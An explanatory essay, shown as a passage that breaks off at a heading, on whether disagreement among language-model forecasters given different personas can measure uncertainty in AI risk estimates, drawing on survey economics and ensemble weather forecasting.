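# Does disagreement among LLM forecasters given different personas measure uncertainty about AI risk?

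## What is a persona panel, and what would it mean for its dispersion to signal uncertainty?

A persona panel is a set of forecasts of the same quantity that one language model produces while playing different people. The researcher writes a short description of each person (a persona), puts it in the prompt, and asks the same question every time. Some researchers use such panels to obtain AI risk estimates, which are numbers for how likely or how large a harm from AI is, or for a quantity used to calculate either. Human experts on these matters are scarce and take longer to answer than a model, which needs only minutes. The answers in a panel usually differ, and researchers might treat their dispersion, meaning how far apart they are, as a sign of how uncertain the estimate is. Economists have long interpreted the dispersion in surveys of professional forecasters this way, and they call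 it "disagreement".

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), a SaferAI project, provides an example of such a panel. It models nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates how much more damage each would do if the attackers had AI help. It treats an attack as a chain of steps, such as breaking in, moving through the network and encrypting the files. The attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the step probabilities, each conditional on the step before. The researchers therefore needed a probability for each step, given an AI of a certain ability. They defined this ability by the hardest task the AI could solve on a hacking benchmark.

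For one of the nine attacks, the researchers ran a modified Delphi study with nine human experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer in rounds, seeing an anonymous summary of the others' answers and revising their own if they wish. This version added a group discussion between rounds. To cover all nine attacks, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different people: a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

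Each persona is only a few lines long and gives a background, an analytical approach and a "bias". For example, the network defender has ten years of experience and makes "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities", and the compliance officer is "risk-averse".

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, have a notation that makes the structure plain. Leaving out the feedback that later rounds add, persona $j$ gives the estimate

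$$\hat q_j = M(Q, E, \pi_j),$$

where $M$ is the base model (the trained language model that produces the answers, whatever persona it receives), $Q$ is the quantity, $E$ is the evidence in the prompt and $\pi_j$ is the persona. Only $\pi_j$ changes from one panel member to the next.

In an invented example, the five answers for one step are 20%, 25%, 30%, 30% and 45%. Some of this spread may be sampling noise, which is the variation in one model's answers when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. Language models generate text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set the temperature to 1.0 "to promote variance" and took one estimate per persona in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a companion paper on the project's method. With only one estimate from each persona, nobody can tell whether the compliance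 officer's 20% is due to the persona or to sampling noise.

Another part of the dispersion may be prompt sensitivity, meaning that the answer changes with the wording or role even though the evidence is the same. A model told that it makes conservative estimates of attackers has a reason to answer low that has nothing to do with attackers. But the evidence may also leave room for both 20% and 45%, with different roles bringing out different reasonable readings of it. The dispersion would then carry information about the world, but we couldn't distinguish this case from prompt sensitivity using the five numbers alone.

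### Forecasts that resolve and quantities that do not

Some AI risk estimates are forecasts that we can later check against the outcome. For example, a panel might forecast the best score on a hacking benchmark as of 31 December 2027, which anyone can look up the next day. If the panel's mean forecast was 70% and the score is 82%, the error is 12 percentage points. With a few hundred such questions, we could test whether the errors were larger where the dispersion was larger.

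The step probabilities in the cyber models, by contrast, are latent quantities, meaning that no single outcome reveals them. Lorenz and Fritz describe such a quantity as a conditional rate over a set of assumptions. Here it is the rate at which attackers of a given skill, with an AI of a given ability, get past a given defence. Even ten attempts would reveal little about it. One success in ten has a probability of about 32% if the true rate is 5% and about 27% if it is 20%, so that result barely helps distinguish the two rates, although one is four times the other. It is also unrealistic to expect ten attempts under exactly the stated conditions, because defenders adapt and the AI in the question may be hypothetical.

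Scoring an estimate directly requires a true value to compare it with, and estimates of AI risk have none. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) contrast this with flood insurance, where modellers can check their predictions against flood records. The catastrophes covered by AI risk models have not happened. Some questions that seem resolvable are also hard to settle. "Will AI-assisted attacks cause a billion dollars of damage next year?" has a date and a threshold, but Jackson and colleagues point out that public vulnerability records typically omit any contribution from AI.

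The remaining evidence is indirect. Lorenz and Fritz test their panels on related quantities with known values, such as the success rate of an AI agent whose benchmark result they withhold from the prompt. How much these tests support an estimate of a latent quantity depends on how similar the two tasks are, which is a matter of judgement.

### Dispersion is not individual uncertainty

A single forecaster can also be uncertain. A point forecast is one number, such as 30%. A density forecast spreads probability over the possible outcomes, and its width is the forecaster's individual uncertainty. A stated range expresses this uncertainty more crudely. The human experts in the SaferAI project gave four numbers for each quantity: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The prompt for the simulated experts also has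 the model consider the lowest and highest plausible values.

Dispersion measures how far apart the forecasters' best guesses are and does not include the range each forecaster gives around their guess. If five forecasters all answer 20%, each with a range from 5% to 50%, the dispersion is zero even though each of them is very uncertain. If their answers instead vary from 5% to 50%, and each forecaster is sure of their own answer to within a percentage point, dispersion is high and individual uncertainty is low.

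The two combine in a simple way. The cyber report by Murray and colleagues pools its experts by picking one at random, drawing from that expert's distribution, and repeating. If forecaster $j$ has a distribution with mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$, and there are $J$ forecasters, the variance of the pool is

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sigma_j^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(\mu_j-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

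The first term is average individual uncertainty and the second is dispersion. Anyone who treats dispersion alone as the estimate's uncertainty assumes that average individual uncertainty is small or rises and falls with dispersion.

For a yes-or-no event, a probability already expresses uncertainty about the outcome. If five forecasters all answer 50%, their answers have no dispersion, even though each forecaster is as uncertain as possible. Dispersion on such questions could therefore at most signal how unsure one should be about the probability itself.

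### Four ways to measure it

Let the forecasts be $p_1,\dots,p_J$ with mean $\bar p$. The standard deviation is

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(p_j-\bar p)^2}.$$

In *When AI Advisors Agree*, Ramdowar (2026) uses this formula for seven simulated investment advisors, all running on Google's Gemini models. He warns that the result is not a standard error for the prediction or a probability interval for the outcome, and that the seven advisors are not independent draws. Some researchers divide by $J-1$ instead of $J$, which makes the figure about 12% larger for a panel of five.

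The interquartile range is the 75th percentile of the forecasts minus the 25th. NIST's *Measures of Scale*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, explains that measures of spread differ in how much weight they give to the centre and the tails. The interquartile range ignores the tails. In a panel of five, it is by the usual convention the second-highest forecast minus the second-lowest, so the highest forecast could double without changing it.

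Both measures are absolute. The coefficient of variation, $D/\bar p$, is a relative measure that expresses the standard deviation as a share of the mean. The cyber report uses it to compare its simulated panel with the human one. Survey economists also use both absolute and relative measures. The Philadelphia Fed's *Cross-Sectional Forecast Dispersion*, a set of data files from the best-known US survey of forecasters, reports interquartile ranges in percentage points for growth rates and as percent differences for levels.

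For probabilities there is a further option, which is to convert each forecast to log-odds and take the standard deviation of those:

$$\ell_j=\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j},\qquad D_\ell=\sqrt{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(\ell_j-\bar\ell)^2}.$$

The choice matters most when the probabilities are small, as they often are in risk models, where multiplying the probabilities of successive steps quickly produces small numbers. Forecasts of 0.1% and 1% for the chance that an attack succeeds are only 0.9 percentage points apart. But the cyber report's baseline for ransomware against smaller companies has about 10 criminal groups making about 200 attempts each per year, and of those 2,000 attempts, 2 would succeed at 0.1% and 20 at 1%. In log-odds the two forecasts are 2.3 apart, while 50% and 50.9%, which are also 0.9 points apart, differ by less than 0.04.

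Here are two invented panels of five, with every measure computed by the formulas above.

| | Panel A: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1% | Panel B: 40%, 45%, 50%, 55%, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.32 points | 7.1 points |
| Interquartile range | 0.3 points | 10 points |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Standard deviation of log-odds | 0.79 | 0.29 |

Panel B's forecasts are about 22 times as spread out as panel A's when measured by standard deviation, but panel A's are nearly three times as spread out as panel B's when measured by log-odds. Greater disagreement in a panel about one risk than another can therefore be an artefact of the measure.

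When a risk model multiplies by a quantity, a relative measure of dispersion is the better default, because a tenfold difference in the input becomes a tenfold difference in the expected harm. However, the coefficient of variation depends on which way the question is put. If panel A reports the chance that the attack *fails*, its coefficient falls from 0.76 to 0.003, although no opinion has changed. Log-odds only change sign, so their dispersion stays the same. But they are infinite at 0% and 100%, so one persona that answers "0%" makes their dispersion undefined. For counts and sums of money, which have no upper limit, the natural equivalent is the ratio between forecasts or the standard deviation of their logarithms.

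### What "signal" could mean

Calling dispersion a signal of uncertainty means claiming that it is related to error. This claim has at least three versions, which support different conclusions.

The weakest is that dispersion is larger on the questions where errors are larger. The ranking test checks this: sort the questions by dispersion and see whether the errors grow along the list, or keep only the least dispersed quarter and see whether its average error is lower. Where answers are simply right or wrong, researchers often use a statistic called AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so that 0.5 is no better than chance. (Low dispersion would play the part of high confidence.)

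A panel that passes is useful for triage, but passing does not justify putting error bars on any estimate. An analyst with hundreds of parameters and money for only a few human experts could send them the parameters on which the personas differ most. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues lists this sort of use, finding the most influential disagreements, as one purpose of a risk model.

A panel can pass the ranking test and still be useless, because the questions its members disagree about may be ones that anybody could have identified as hard. In Ramdowar's example, one asset has a stable price history and another has a volatile one. The simulated advisors agree about the stable asset and differ about the volatile one, and their errors are smaller on the stable asset. But a forecaster who predicted no change in either price might also have had smaller errors on the stable asset.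 In that case, the advisors' agreement only shows which asset is easier to forecast, which was already clear from the price history.

The added-value test therefore checks whether dispersion predicts error better than simple facts known without the panel. For AI risk, those facts might include how far ahead the forecast extends, how far the AI in the question exceeds today's best, and whether the quantity is a probability or an open-ended count. One can run the test by comparing high-dispersion and low-dispersion questions that are alike in these respects. If their errors still differ, the user has reason to consider dispersion when deciding which estimates to look at first. If not, sorting by time horizon works as well and doesn't require a panel, though the panel's average may still be useful.

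The strongest claim is about amounts: that a dispersion of five points goes with errors of about that size. Weather forecasters have a standard version of this size test, because they too run one model many times, from slightly different starting conditions, and want to know whether the spread of the runs can be trusted. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, state the condition. If the truth is exchangeable with the $n$ members, so that nobody could pick it out statistically as the odd one, then on average over many forecasts

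$$\text{mean squared error of the panel mean}=\frac{n+1}{n}\times\text{average variance of the panel},$$

with the variance computed by dividing by $n-1$. The simplest case shows where the factor comes from. If the members and the truth are independent draws from one distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the truth contributes $\sigma^2$ to the squared error and the panel mean contributes another $\sigma^2/n$.

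For five personas the factor is 1.2. If the standard deviation is 2 points on every question, the typical (root mean square) error should be about 2.2 points. If the error is actually 10 points, the dispersion understates it more than fourfold. The usual explanation is common error, the part of the forecast error that all members share. If every persona is 10 points too high, the differences between them are unaffected, so the dispersion doesn't reflect the error.

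The condition applies to numerical outcomes such as benchmark scores. A yes-or-no outcome is always 0 or 1, so it can't be treated as another panel member's answer, such as 30%. The comparison also needs many forecasts, because on a single question the truth may be far from a good panel's estimates by chance. Dirkson and Buehner show that even then the equality is necessary but not sufficient, because faults in an ensemble can offset one another. A panel with the same dispersion on every question could satisfy the equality on average, but its dispersion wouldn't help identify which estimates to distrust.

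So passing the size test does not guarantee passing the ranking test, or vice versa. For example, dividing correctly sized dispersions by ten would leave their ranking unchanged but make them all far too small. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction for confidence scores in general, where neither good ranking nor correct scaling implies the other.

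Which test matters depends on how the panel is used. Jackson and colleagues argue that directional estimates may be enough for choosing between mitigations, while setting a risk threshold may call for conservative assumptions and upper bounds. A panel has to pass the size test before its dispersion can be used to build an upper bound. If a panel ranks well but its dispersion has the wrong scale, multiplying the dispersion by a factor fitted to past errors on resolved questions could in principle correct it. Applying that factor to a latent quantity assumes that the model makes the same kind of errors about that quantity as it does on resolved questions.

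## Why do economists read disagreement among forecasters as uncertainty?

Economists still treat dispersion as a sign of uncertainty. In November 2025, for example, the National Association for Business Economics surveyed 42 forecasters of the US economy. CFO Dive quoted the survey's chair, Yalena Maleyev, who called the dispersion of their job-growth forecasts "unusually wide, underscoring elevated uncertainty about labor demand". Dispersion doesn't always match the uncertainty of individual forecasters, so this inference is justified only under certain conditions.

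### What the surveys ask

Much of the research on this question uses two surveys. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990. The panel has averaged about 40 people since then, according to *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022). The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) had 32 respondents. Recent participants include economists at Morgan Stanley, Visa, several universities and the Plastics Industry Association. They give point forecasts of growth, unemployment, inflation and other quantities for the coming quarters and years. For some of these, they also give a density forecast by dividing 100% probability among ranges set by the Philadelphia Fed, such as 11 ranges for real GDP growth in 2027.

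The European Central Bank (ECB) started its own survey for the euro area in 1999. *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF*, by Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues, reports that an average of 58 forecasters have answered each quarter. They forecast inflation, GDP growth and unemployment for horizons from the current year to four or five years ahead, again giving both a number and a set of probabilities. The ECB looks for panel members who have experience forecasting the euro area and who produce their forecasts independently. Some organisations have left because they joined forecasting networks and no longer had independent forecasts.

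Most surveys of professionals don't ask for density forecasts, probably partly because they are more work for organisers and respondents. Organisers have to choose the ranges in advance, and they can choose badly. In early 2009 the ECB's respondents were so pessimistic about growth that they put much of their probability in the lowest range, which had no lower limit, so researchers struggle to calculate how uncertain the respondents were. The US survey's inflation ranges have changed from one percentage point wide to two, back to one, and then to half a point, which makes it hard to compare the widths of density forecasts across decades. Respondents also have less to go on when they give probabilities. In a 2023 questionnaire, most of the ECB's panel said they used models adjusted by judgement for their short- and medium-term point forecasts, but relied mainly on judgement for their probabilities.

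Economists want to measure uncertainty because firms that are unsure about the future may put off investing and hiring. Researchers who have only point forecasts can still compute their dispersion, so disagreement became a stand-in for uncertainty. Clements and colleagues describe this as still common practice where no direct measure exists. For instance, Baker, Bloom and Davis made forecasters' disagreement about inflation and government spending one component of their index of economic policy uncertainty.

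### Why forecasters differ

Economists read disagreement as uncertainty on the intuition that competent forecasters agree when the evidence is good. If the available data narrow next quarter's inflation down to a tenth of a percentage point, forecasters who know the data will give similar answers. They have to use more judgement when the data leave a wide range open, and their judgements will differ.

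Forecasters can be uncertain without disagreeing. For example, everyone who forecasts the roll of a fair die and wants to minimize the expected squared error will answer 3.5.

How well the intuition works for the economy depends on why forecasters differ. If they were all rational, had the same information and knew how the economy works, they would have no reason to disagree. Clements and colleagues list several ways real forecasters depart from this ideal.

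One is information. Some forecasters have better sources than others, and some are slow to update. Binder, McElroy and Sheng, in *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, model forecasters who receive both public and private information, and a stripped-down case of such a model is instructive. Suppose that all forecasters start from the same public view of next year's inflation, with standard deviation $\tau$. Each then receives a private signal, which equals the truth plus independent noise with standard deviation $s$. A forecaster who weighs the two correctly moves from the public view towards the signal by the fraction

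$$k=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

Disagreement, measured by the standard deviation of the forecasts, is then $ks$, and each forecaster's individual uncertainty is $\tau\sqrt{1-k}$.

Disagreement alone can't distinguish forecasters with very noisy signals from forecasters with very precise ones. Let $\tau$ be 1 percentage point. If the signals are very noisy ($s=3$), $k$ is 0.1, disagreement is 0.3 and individual uncertainty is 0.95. If they are very precise ($s=1/3$), $k$ is 0.9 and disagreement is again 0.3, but individual uncertainty is only 0.32. Forecasters with noisy signals agree because they mostly ignore them, and forecasters with precise signals agree because the signals are nearly right.

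But suppose the noisy signals stay as they are and the public view becomes vaguer, with $\tau$ rising from 1 to 2. Forecasters now rely more on their own signals, so disagreement rises from 0.3 to 0.92. Individual uncertainty also rises, from 0.95 to 1.66. This case supports reading disagreement as uncertainty, because both rise when the future gets harder to predict from shared knowledge.

Forecasters also use different models of the economy. For example, in the third quarter of 2026, the Philadelphia Fed asked forecasters about the natural rate of unemployment, which is the rate when the economy is in equilibrium. Of the 24 who answered, only half said they used it in their forecasts, and their estimates of it ranged from 3.70% to 4.50%. Dovern (2014), in *Confronting Models of Disagreement with SPF Data*, likewise found that euro area forecasters disagree about the structure of the economy.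 He also found that they disagree more in downturns, as one would expect if different models give similar forecasts in familiar conditions and diverge in unfamiliar ones.

Forecasters can revise their forecasts in opposite directions after seeing the same news. In July 2026, after a conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices and then eased, the ECB (2026) gave all its respondents the same recent data. Some lowered their inflation forecasts for 2026 because energy prices had fallen sharply since mid-June. Others raised theirs because the conflict had lasted longer than they had expected. The average forecast stayed at 2.7%. Such disagreement should grow when events are unusual, because forecasters then have few precedents for judging which effect will dominate.

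The remaining reason is that forecasters may have different loss functions, meaning that they differ in how bad they consider an error of a given size and direction. Suppose two forecasters have the same normal distribution in mind. One dislikes errors in both directions equally and reports the middle. The other considers each point of underestimation three times as bad as each point of overestimation, and so reports the 75th percentile. If the distribution has a standard deviation of 1, their forecasts are 0.67 apart. If it has a standard deviation of 2, they are 1.35 apart, although the two still agree on every probability. So disagreement can grow with uncertainty even when it doesn't come from different beliefs.

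There is a reasonable argument that disagreement should rise when the future becomes harder to predict, but it doesn't have to. Forecasters who use similar models and sources can all become less sure while their forecasts stay close together. Some disagreement also exists in calm times, since Clements and colleagues cite evidence that certain forecasters are persistently higher or lower than their peers. A constant gap between an optimist and a pessimist is little evidence of whether this year is more uncertain than last year.

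### The variance of a pooled forecast

Where density forecasts exist, the exact relation between disagreement and individual uncertainty is the formula given earlier for the variance of a pool, which is a case of the law of total variance. To derive it, take an outcome $X$ drawn from forecaster $j$'s density, which has mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$, and split its distance from the average of the means, $\bar\mu$, into two parts:

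$$X-\bar\mu=(X-\mu_j)+(\mu_j-\bar\mu).$$

When we square both sides and average over many draws from forecaster $j$, the first part contributes $\sigma_j^2$ and the second contributes $(\mu_j-\bar\mu)^2$. The cross term disappears because the draws average $\mu_j$, so $X-\mu_j$ averages zero. Averaging over all the forecasters then shows that the variance of the pool is the average individual variance plus the dispersion of the means.

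This doesn't assume that the forecasters are rational, independent or accurate. Researchers often use the point forecasts in place of the means $\mu_j$, but the two can differ because neither survey tells respondents whether to report a mean, a median or a mode.

Total uncertainty combines the variances of individual uncertainty and disagreement, not their standard deviations. For longer-term inflation, Allayioti and colleagues report individual uncertainty of around 0.8 percentage points since 2020, and disagreement that has averaged around 0.2 over the survey's history. Together these give $\sqrt{0.8^2+0.2^2}=0.82$, so removing the disagreement would hardly change the total.

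Disagreement and individual uncertainty can also move in opposite directions. The ECB's report on its January 2026 survey (ECB, 2026) found that overall uncertainty about inflation two years ahead had fallen slightly, because disagreement rose slightly but individual uncertainty fell by more. Anyone who saw only the point forecasts would have concluded that uncertainty was rising. A Banque de France blog post describes a wider gap between the two, using the same survey's data up to the end of 2025. Disagreement about the year ahead was very low, with everyone expecting inflation near the ECB's 2% target, but the range of outcomes that each forecaster considered possible was exceptionally wide.

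### What disagreement leaves out

Someone who has only point forecasts can't use the law of total variance to calculate uncertainty, because they don't know the average individual variance. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, worked out what that missing part consists of by starting from forecast errors.

Let $y$ be the outcome and $p_j$ forecaster $j$'s point forecast. Divide the error into a part that all forecasters share and a part of the forecaster's own:

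$$y-p_j=\lambda+\varepsilon_j.$$

The shared part $\lambda$ is the combined effect of all shocks to the economy between the forecast and the outcome, such as a war or a bank failure that nobody could have foreseen. The forecaster's own part $\varepsilon_j$ comes from the differences in information, models and interpretation described above.

Lahiri and Sheng assume that both parts average zero, so that forecasters have no systematic bias. They also assume that a forecaster's own error is uncorrelated with the future shocks and with the other forecasters' own errors. Write $\sigma_\lambda^2$ for the variance of the common shocks as forecasters perceive it in advance, and $\sigma_{\varepsilon j}^2$ for the variance of forecaster $j$'s own error. Because the two parts are uncorrelated, forecaster $j$'s total uncertainty is $\sigma_\lambda^2+\sigma_{\varepsilon j}^2$. The average over forecasters,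 which Lahiri and Sheng take as aggregate uncertainty, is

$$U=\sigma_\lambda^2+\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sigma_{\varepsilon j}^2.$$

Next, compare one forecast with the average forecast. Since $p_j=y-\lambda-\varepsilon_j$,

$$p_j-\bar p=-(\varepsilon_j-\bar\varepsilon).$$

The outcome and the common shocks are the same for everyone, so they cancel. Only the forecasters' own errors affect how far apart they are. If $D^2$ is the variance of the point forecasts, computed by dividing by $J-1$, its expected value is the average of the $\sigma_{\varepsilon j}^2$. Substituting this into the formula for $U$ gives

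$$U=\mathbb{E}[D^2]+\sigma_\lambda^2.$$

Aggregate uncertainty equals disagreement among forecasters plus the perceived variability of future common shocks, $\sigma_\lambda^2$. Researchers who use disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty therefore measure one component of it but omit $\sigma_\lambda^2$, which they cannot recover by adding more forecasters.

Suppose that the common shocks have a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point and disagreement is 0.3. Total uncertainty, again as a standard deviation, is $\sqrt{1.0^2+0.3^2}=1.04$. If the common shocks double to 2.0, the total becomes $\sqrt{2.0^2+0.3^2}=2.02$. Uncertainty has nearly doubled and disagreement has not moved. Other combinations give very different results:

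| Common shocks | Disagreement | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.04 |
| 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.02 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.61 |

With common shocks of 1.0, doubling disagreement raises the total by only 12%. With common shocks of 0.1, it nearly doubles the total.

The assumption of no systematic bias matters because, if all the forecasters rely on the same faulty statistic or outdated model, their shared mistake cancels from $p_j-\bar p$ just as a future shock does. The common error then includes that mistake as well as the shocks. This is a particular worry when one language model produces all the forecasts. Common errors can be large even among human forecasters. Allayioti and colleagues report that, for 2020 to 2023, the ECB panel's average two-year-ahead inflation forecasts were all too low, by 5.19 percentage points on average. We can't tell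 from these figures alone how much of that error was bad luck, from the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine, and how much was shared misjudgement.

Economists use "aggregate uncertainty" for different things, which is why Lahiri and Sheng's formula can seem to contradict the law of total variance. The ECB means the width of the pooled forecast, which is average individual uncertainty plus disagreement. Lahiri and Sheng mean average individual uncertainty, which already includes an amount equal to disagreement if forecasters judge their own errors correctly. In the first row of the table, such forecasters would each state a standard deviation of 1.04, and pooling their densities would give $\sqrt{1.04^2+0.3^2}=1.09$. Pooling counts the forecasters' own errors twice, once in the width of each density and once in the distance between them. Clements and colleagues therefore advise against using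 the width of the pooled forecast to measure aggregate uncertainty.

### When disagreement is a good proxy

The decomposition implies that disagreement measures uncertainty best when common shocks are stable and the horizon is short. If $\sigma_\lambda^2$ stays the same from one survey to the next, uncertainty and disagreement rise and fall together. Disagreement then ranks the surveys correctly, as the ranking test requires, but it may greatly understate how uncertain each forecast is. With common shocks of 1.0 and disagreement of 0.3, disagreement understates uncertainty by a factor of more than three.

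A short horizon also brings disagreement closer to the total amount of uncertainty. Few shocks can occur between the forecast and the outcome, so $\sigma_\lambda^2$ is small and disagreement makes up most of the total. Suppose that each quarter brings an independent shock with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the effects add up. The common part then has a standard deviation of 0.5 after one quarter, 1.0 after four and 2.0 after sixteen. Moving from a one-year to a four-year horizon therefore has the same effect as the doubling in the worked example, even though the economy is no more turbulent.

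Disagreement need not grow with the forecast horizon, and may even shrink, because forecasters with no useful information about a distant year tend to fall back on the same long-run value. This is consistent with the ECB's survey from 1999 to 2019, in which disagreement about inflation was on average similar for one year ahead, two years ahead and the longer term, while individual uncertainty generally increased with the horizon. In July 2026, about 65% of respondents forecast inflation of exactly 2.0% for 2031, which is the ECB's target. Their agreement mostly reflects confidence in the central bank, so it isn't evidence that they know much about energy prices or wages in 2031.

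Disagreement can also be a useful proxy for uncertainty if the variance of common shocks changes over time but tends to rise when disagreement does, as might happen in a crisis that both confuses forecasters and makes further shocks likely. Point forecasts alone can't show whether this happens, because $\sigma_\lambda^2$ cancels out of every difference between them. Economists have therefore had to compare disagreement with density forecasts and with the errors that forecasters went on to make.

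## How well has disagreement tracked uncertainty in economic surveys?

Some surveys collect both point and density forecasts, so economists can test whether disagreement tracks uncertainty. For each survey round, they measure how far apart the point forecasts are and how wide the individual densities are on average, then check whether the two rise and fall together. The correlations range from −0.53 to 0.81, depending on the survey, the years and the measure.

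### The first US findings

The early studies found a positive relationship between disagreement and uncertainty. In 1987 Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros compared the two in US data from late 1968 to mid-1981 and found a modest positive association, which they took as some support for reading disagreement as "a symptom of greater uncertainty". In 2003 Paolo Giordani and Paul Söderlind extended the sample and found a positive relationship that was statistically significant and large enough to matter.

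In *The Measurement and Behavior of Uncertainty*, Rich, Song and Tracy (2012) summarise two objections to the 2003 result that Robert Rich and Joseph Tracy raised in 2010. First, Giordani and Söderlind measured disagreement between the means of the density forecasts, but people who need a proxy have only point forecasts. Second, they measured uncertainty by fitting a normal curve to each forecaster's probabilities, and many of the curves fitted badly.

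Boero, Smith and Wallis (2014) show in *The Measurement and Characteristics of Professional Forecasters' Uncertainty* that fitting a normal curve to a forecaster's probabilities can mismeasure their uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability to inflation between 1.5% and 2%, and 70% to inflation between 2% and 2.5%. The best-fitting normal curve has zero width, with all its probability at 2%. The fitting software stops searching before it reaches zero, so the width it reports depends on when it stops. Using other measures on US data from 1968 to the early 2000s, Rich and Tracy found little evidence that disagreement was a useful proxy for uncertainty.

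### The Bank of England and ECB surveys

Boero, Smith and Wallis's first study of the Bank of England's survey, covering 1996 to 2005, found only a weak correlation between disagreement and uncertainty. Their 2014 paper found correlations between 0.54 and 0.81 in 27 quarterly surveys from May 2006 to November 2012, most with just over twenty respondents. Boero and colleagues measured uncertainty as the square root of the average individual variance, and disagreement as half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the point forecasts, which equals the standard deviation if the forecasts are normally distributed.

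Rich and colleagues measured uncertainty and disagreement in the ECB's survey from 1999 to 2011 in two ways. First, they estimated average individual uncertainty by subtracting the variance of the point forecasts from the variance of the pooled density. Second, they used the median forecaster's interquartile range for uncertainty and the interquartile range of the point forecasts for disagreement. The table's ECB columns give the variance-based correlation first and the interquartile one second.

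| Forecast | Bank of England, 2006–2012 | ECB, 1999–2011 | ECB, 1999 to mid-2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one year ahead | 0.77 | 0.46, 0.17 | −0.15, −0.51 |
| Inflation, two years ahead | 0.76 | 0.29, 0.14 | −0.37, −0.53 |
| Growth, one year ahead | 0.54 | 0.13, 0.16 | 0.24, 0.04 |
| Growth, two years ahead | 0.67 | 0.28, 0.35 | −0.06, −0.10 |

Even in the most favourable ECB case, disagreement accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in uncertainty. Before the financial crisis, six of the eight correlations between the two were negative.

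### Calm and volatile periods

Part of the difference between these results is a matter of how much there was to track. Suppose that disagreement and uncertainty share a common movement with variance $v_c$, and that each also has independent noise with variance $v_n$. Their correlation is then

$$r=\frac{v_c}{v_c+v_n}.$$

If the standard deviation is 0.1 for the noise and 0.03 for the common movement, the correlation is 0.08. If a crisis raises the standard deviation of the common movement to 0.2, the correlation rises to 0.80, although the link between the two is unchanged.

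Boero and colleagues attribute their change of answer to the financial crisis, when disagreement and uncertainty both jumped. In the years of their first study, UK inflation had stayed between 1.9% and 3.2%, and neither measure had moved much. The US results follow a similar pattern. Zarnowitz and Lambros's sample is dominated by the high inflation of the 1970s, while the later studies with negative findings add two calmer decades. Boero and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful proxy for uncertainty when it fluctuates a lot, but that its small movements mean little.

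This conclusion warrants caution. The high British correlations come mainly from the start of one crisis, so the 27 surveys are closer to one observation than to 27. Lahiri and Sheng, whose decomposition the previous section described, found the opposite pattern in US data, where disagreement was meaningfully related to uncertainty only in periods of low volatility. The formula also can't produce the negative correlations in the ECB survey before 2007.

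The ECB survey covers the same crisis, but its correlations are much lower. Disagreement spiked in 2008 and had returned to its usual range by 2011, but forecasters' stated uncertainty about inflation, which had been rising since mid-2007, kept rising. Anyone relying on disagreement would have noticed the start of the crisis but then wrongly concluded that forecasters had regained their confidence.

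### Are the forecasters who stand apart less certain?

The studies above compare averages across survey rounds. In *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, Rich and Tracy (2018) instead followed individual members of the ECB panel from 1999 to 2017. They measured each forecaster's disagreement as the average distance between that person's point forecast and everyone else's, and uncertainty as the interquartile range of the person's own forecast distribution.

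For growth one year ahead, a forecaster who was one percentage point further from the others gave a probability distribution about 0.11 points wider. This relationship is statistically significant but explains only 0.6% of the variation in uncertainty. When Rich and Tracy allowed for differences between survey rounds and for each forecaster's usual level of uncertainty, the difference fell to 0.014 points. The results for inflation were similar, and the relationship for unemployment was slightly negative after the same adjustments. Splitting the sample into 1999–2007 and 2010–2017 made little difference, so individual forecasters' disagreement tracked their uncertainty no better in volatile times.

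One reason is that stated uncertainty is largely a personal trait. Lasting differences between forecasters account for 39% to 48% of its variation, and differences between survey rounds for only 8% to 12%. About three-quarters of the forecasters in the most uncertain quarter of the panel are still in that quarter in the next survey. Differences between survey rounds account for much more of the variation in disagreement, 29% to 44%.

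These figures also limit what the study can show about the proxy. A measure that changes only from one round to the next could explain at most 8% to 12% of the variation in individual uncertainty, even if it tracked average uncertainty perfectly. The low explanatory power is strong evidence that an outlying forecast doesn't indicate an unsure forecaster, but weaker evidence about whether surveys with more disagreement also have more uncertainty.

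Rich and Tracy found a stronger relationship when they measured the distance between forecasters' whole densities instead of their point forecasts. On its own, this measure explained 5% to 10% of the variation in uncertainty. But two densities with the same centre and different widths count as disagreeing under this measure, so some of the relationship comes from how the measure is defined. Someone with only point forecasts also can't calculate it.

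### Above and below the inflation target

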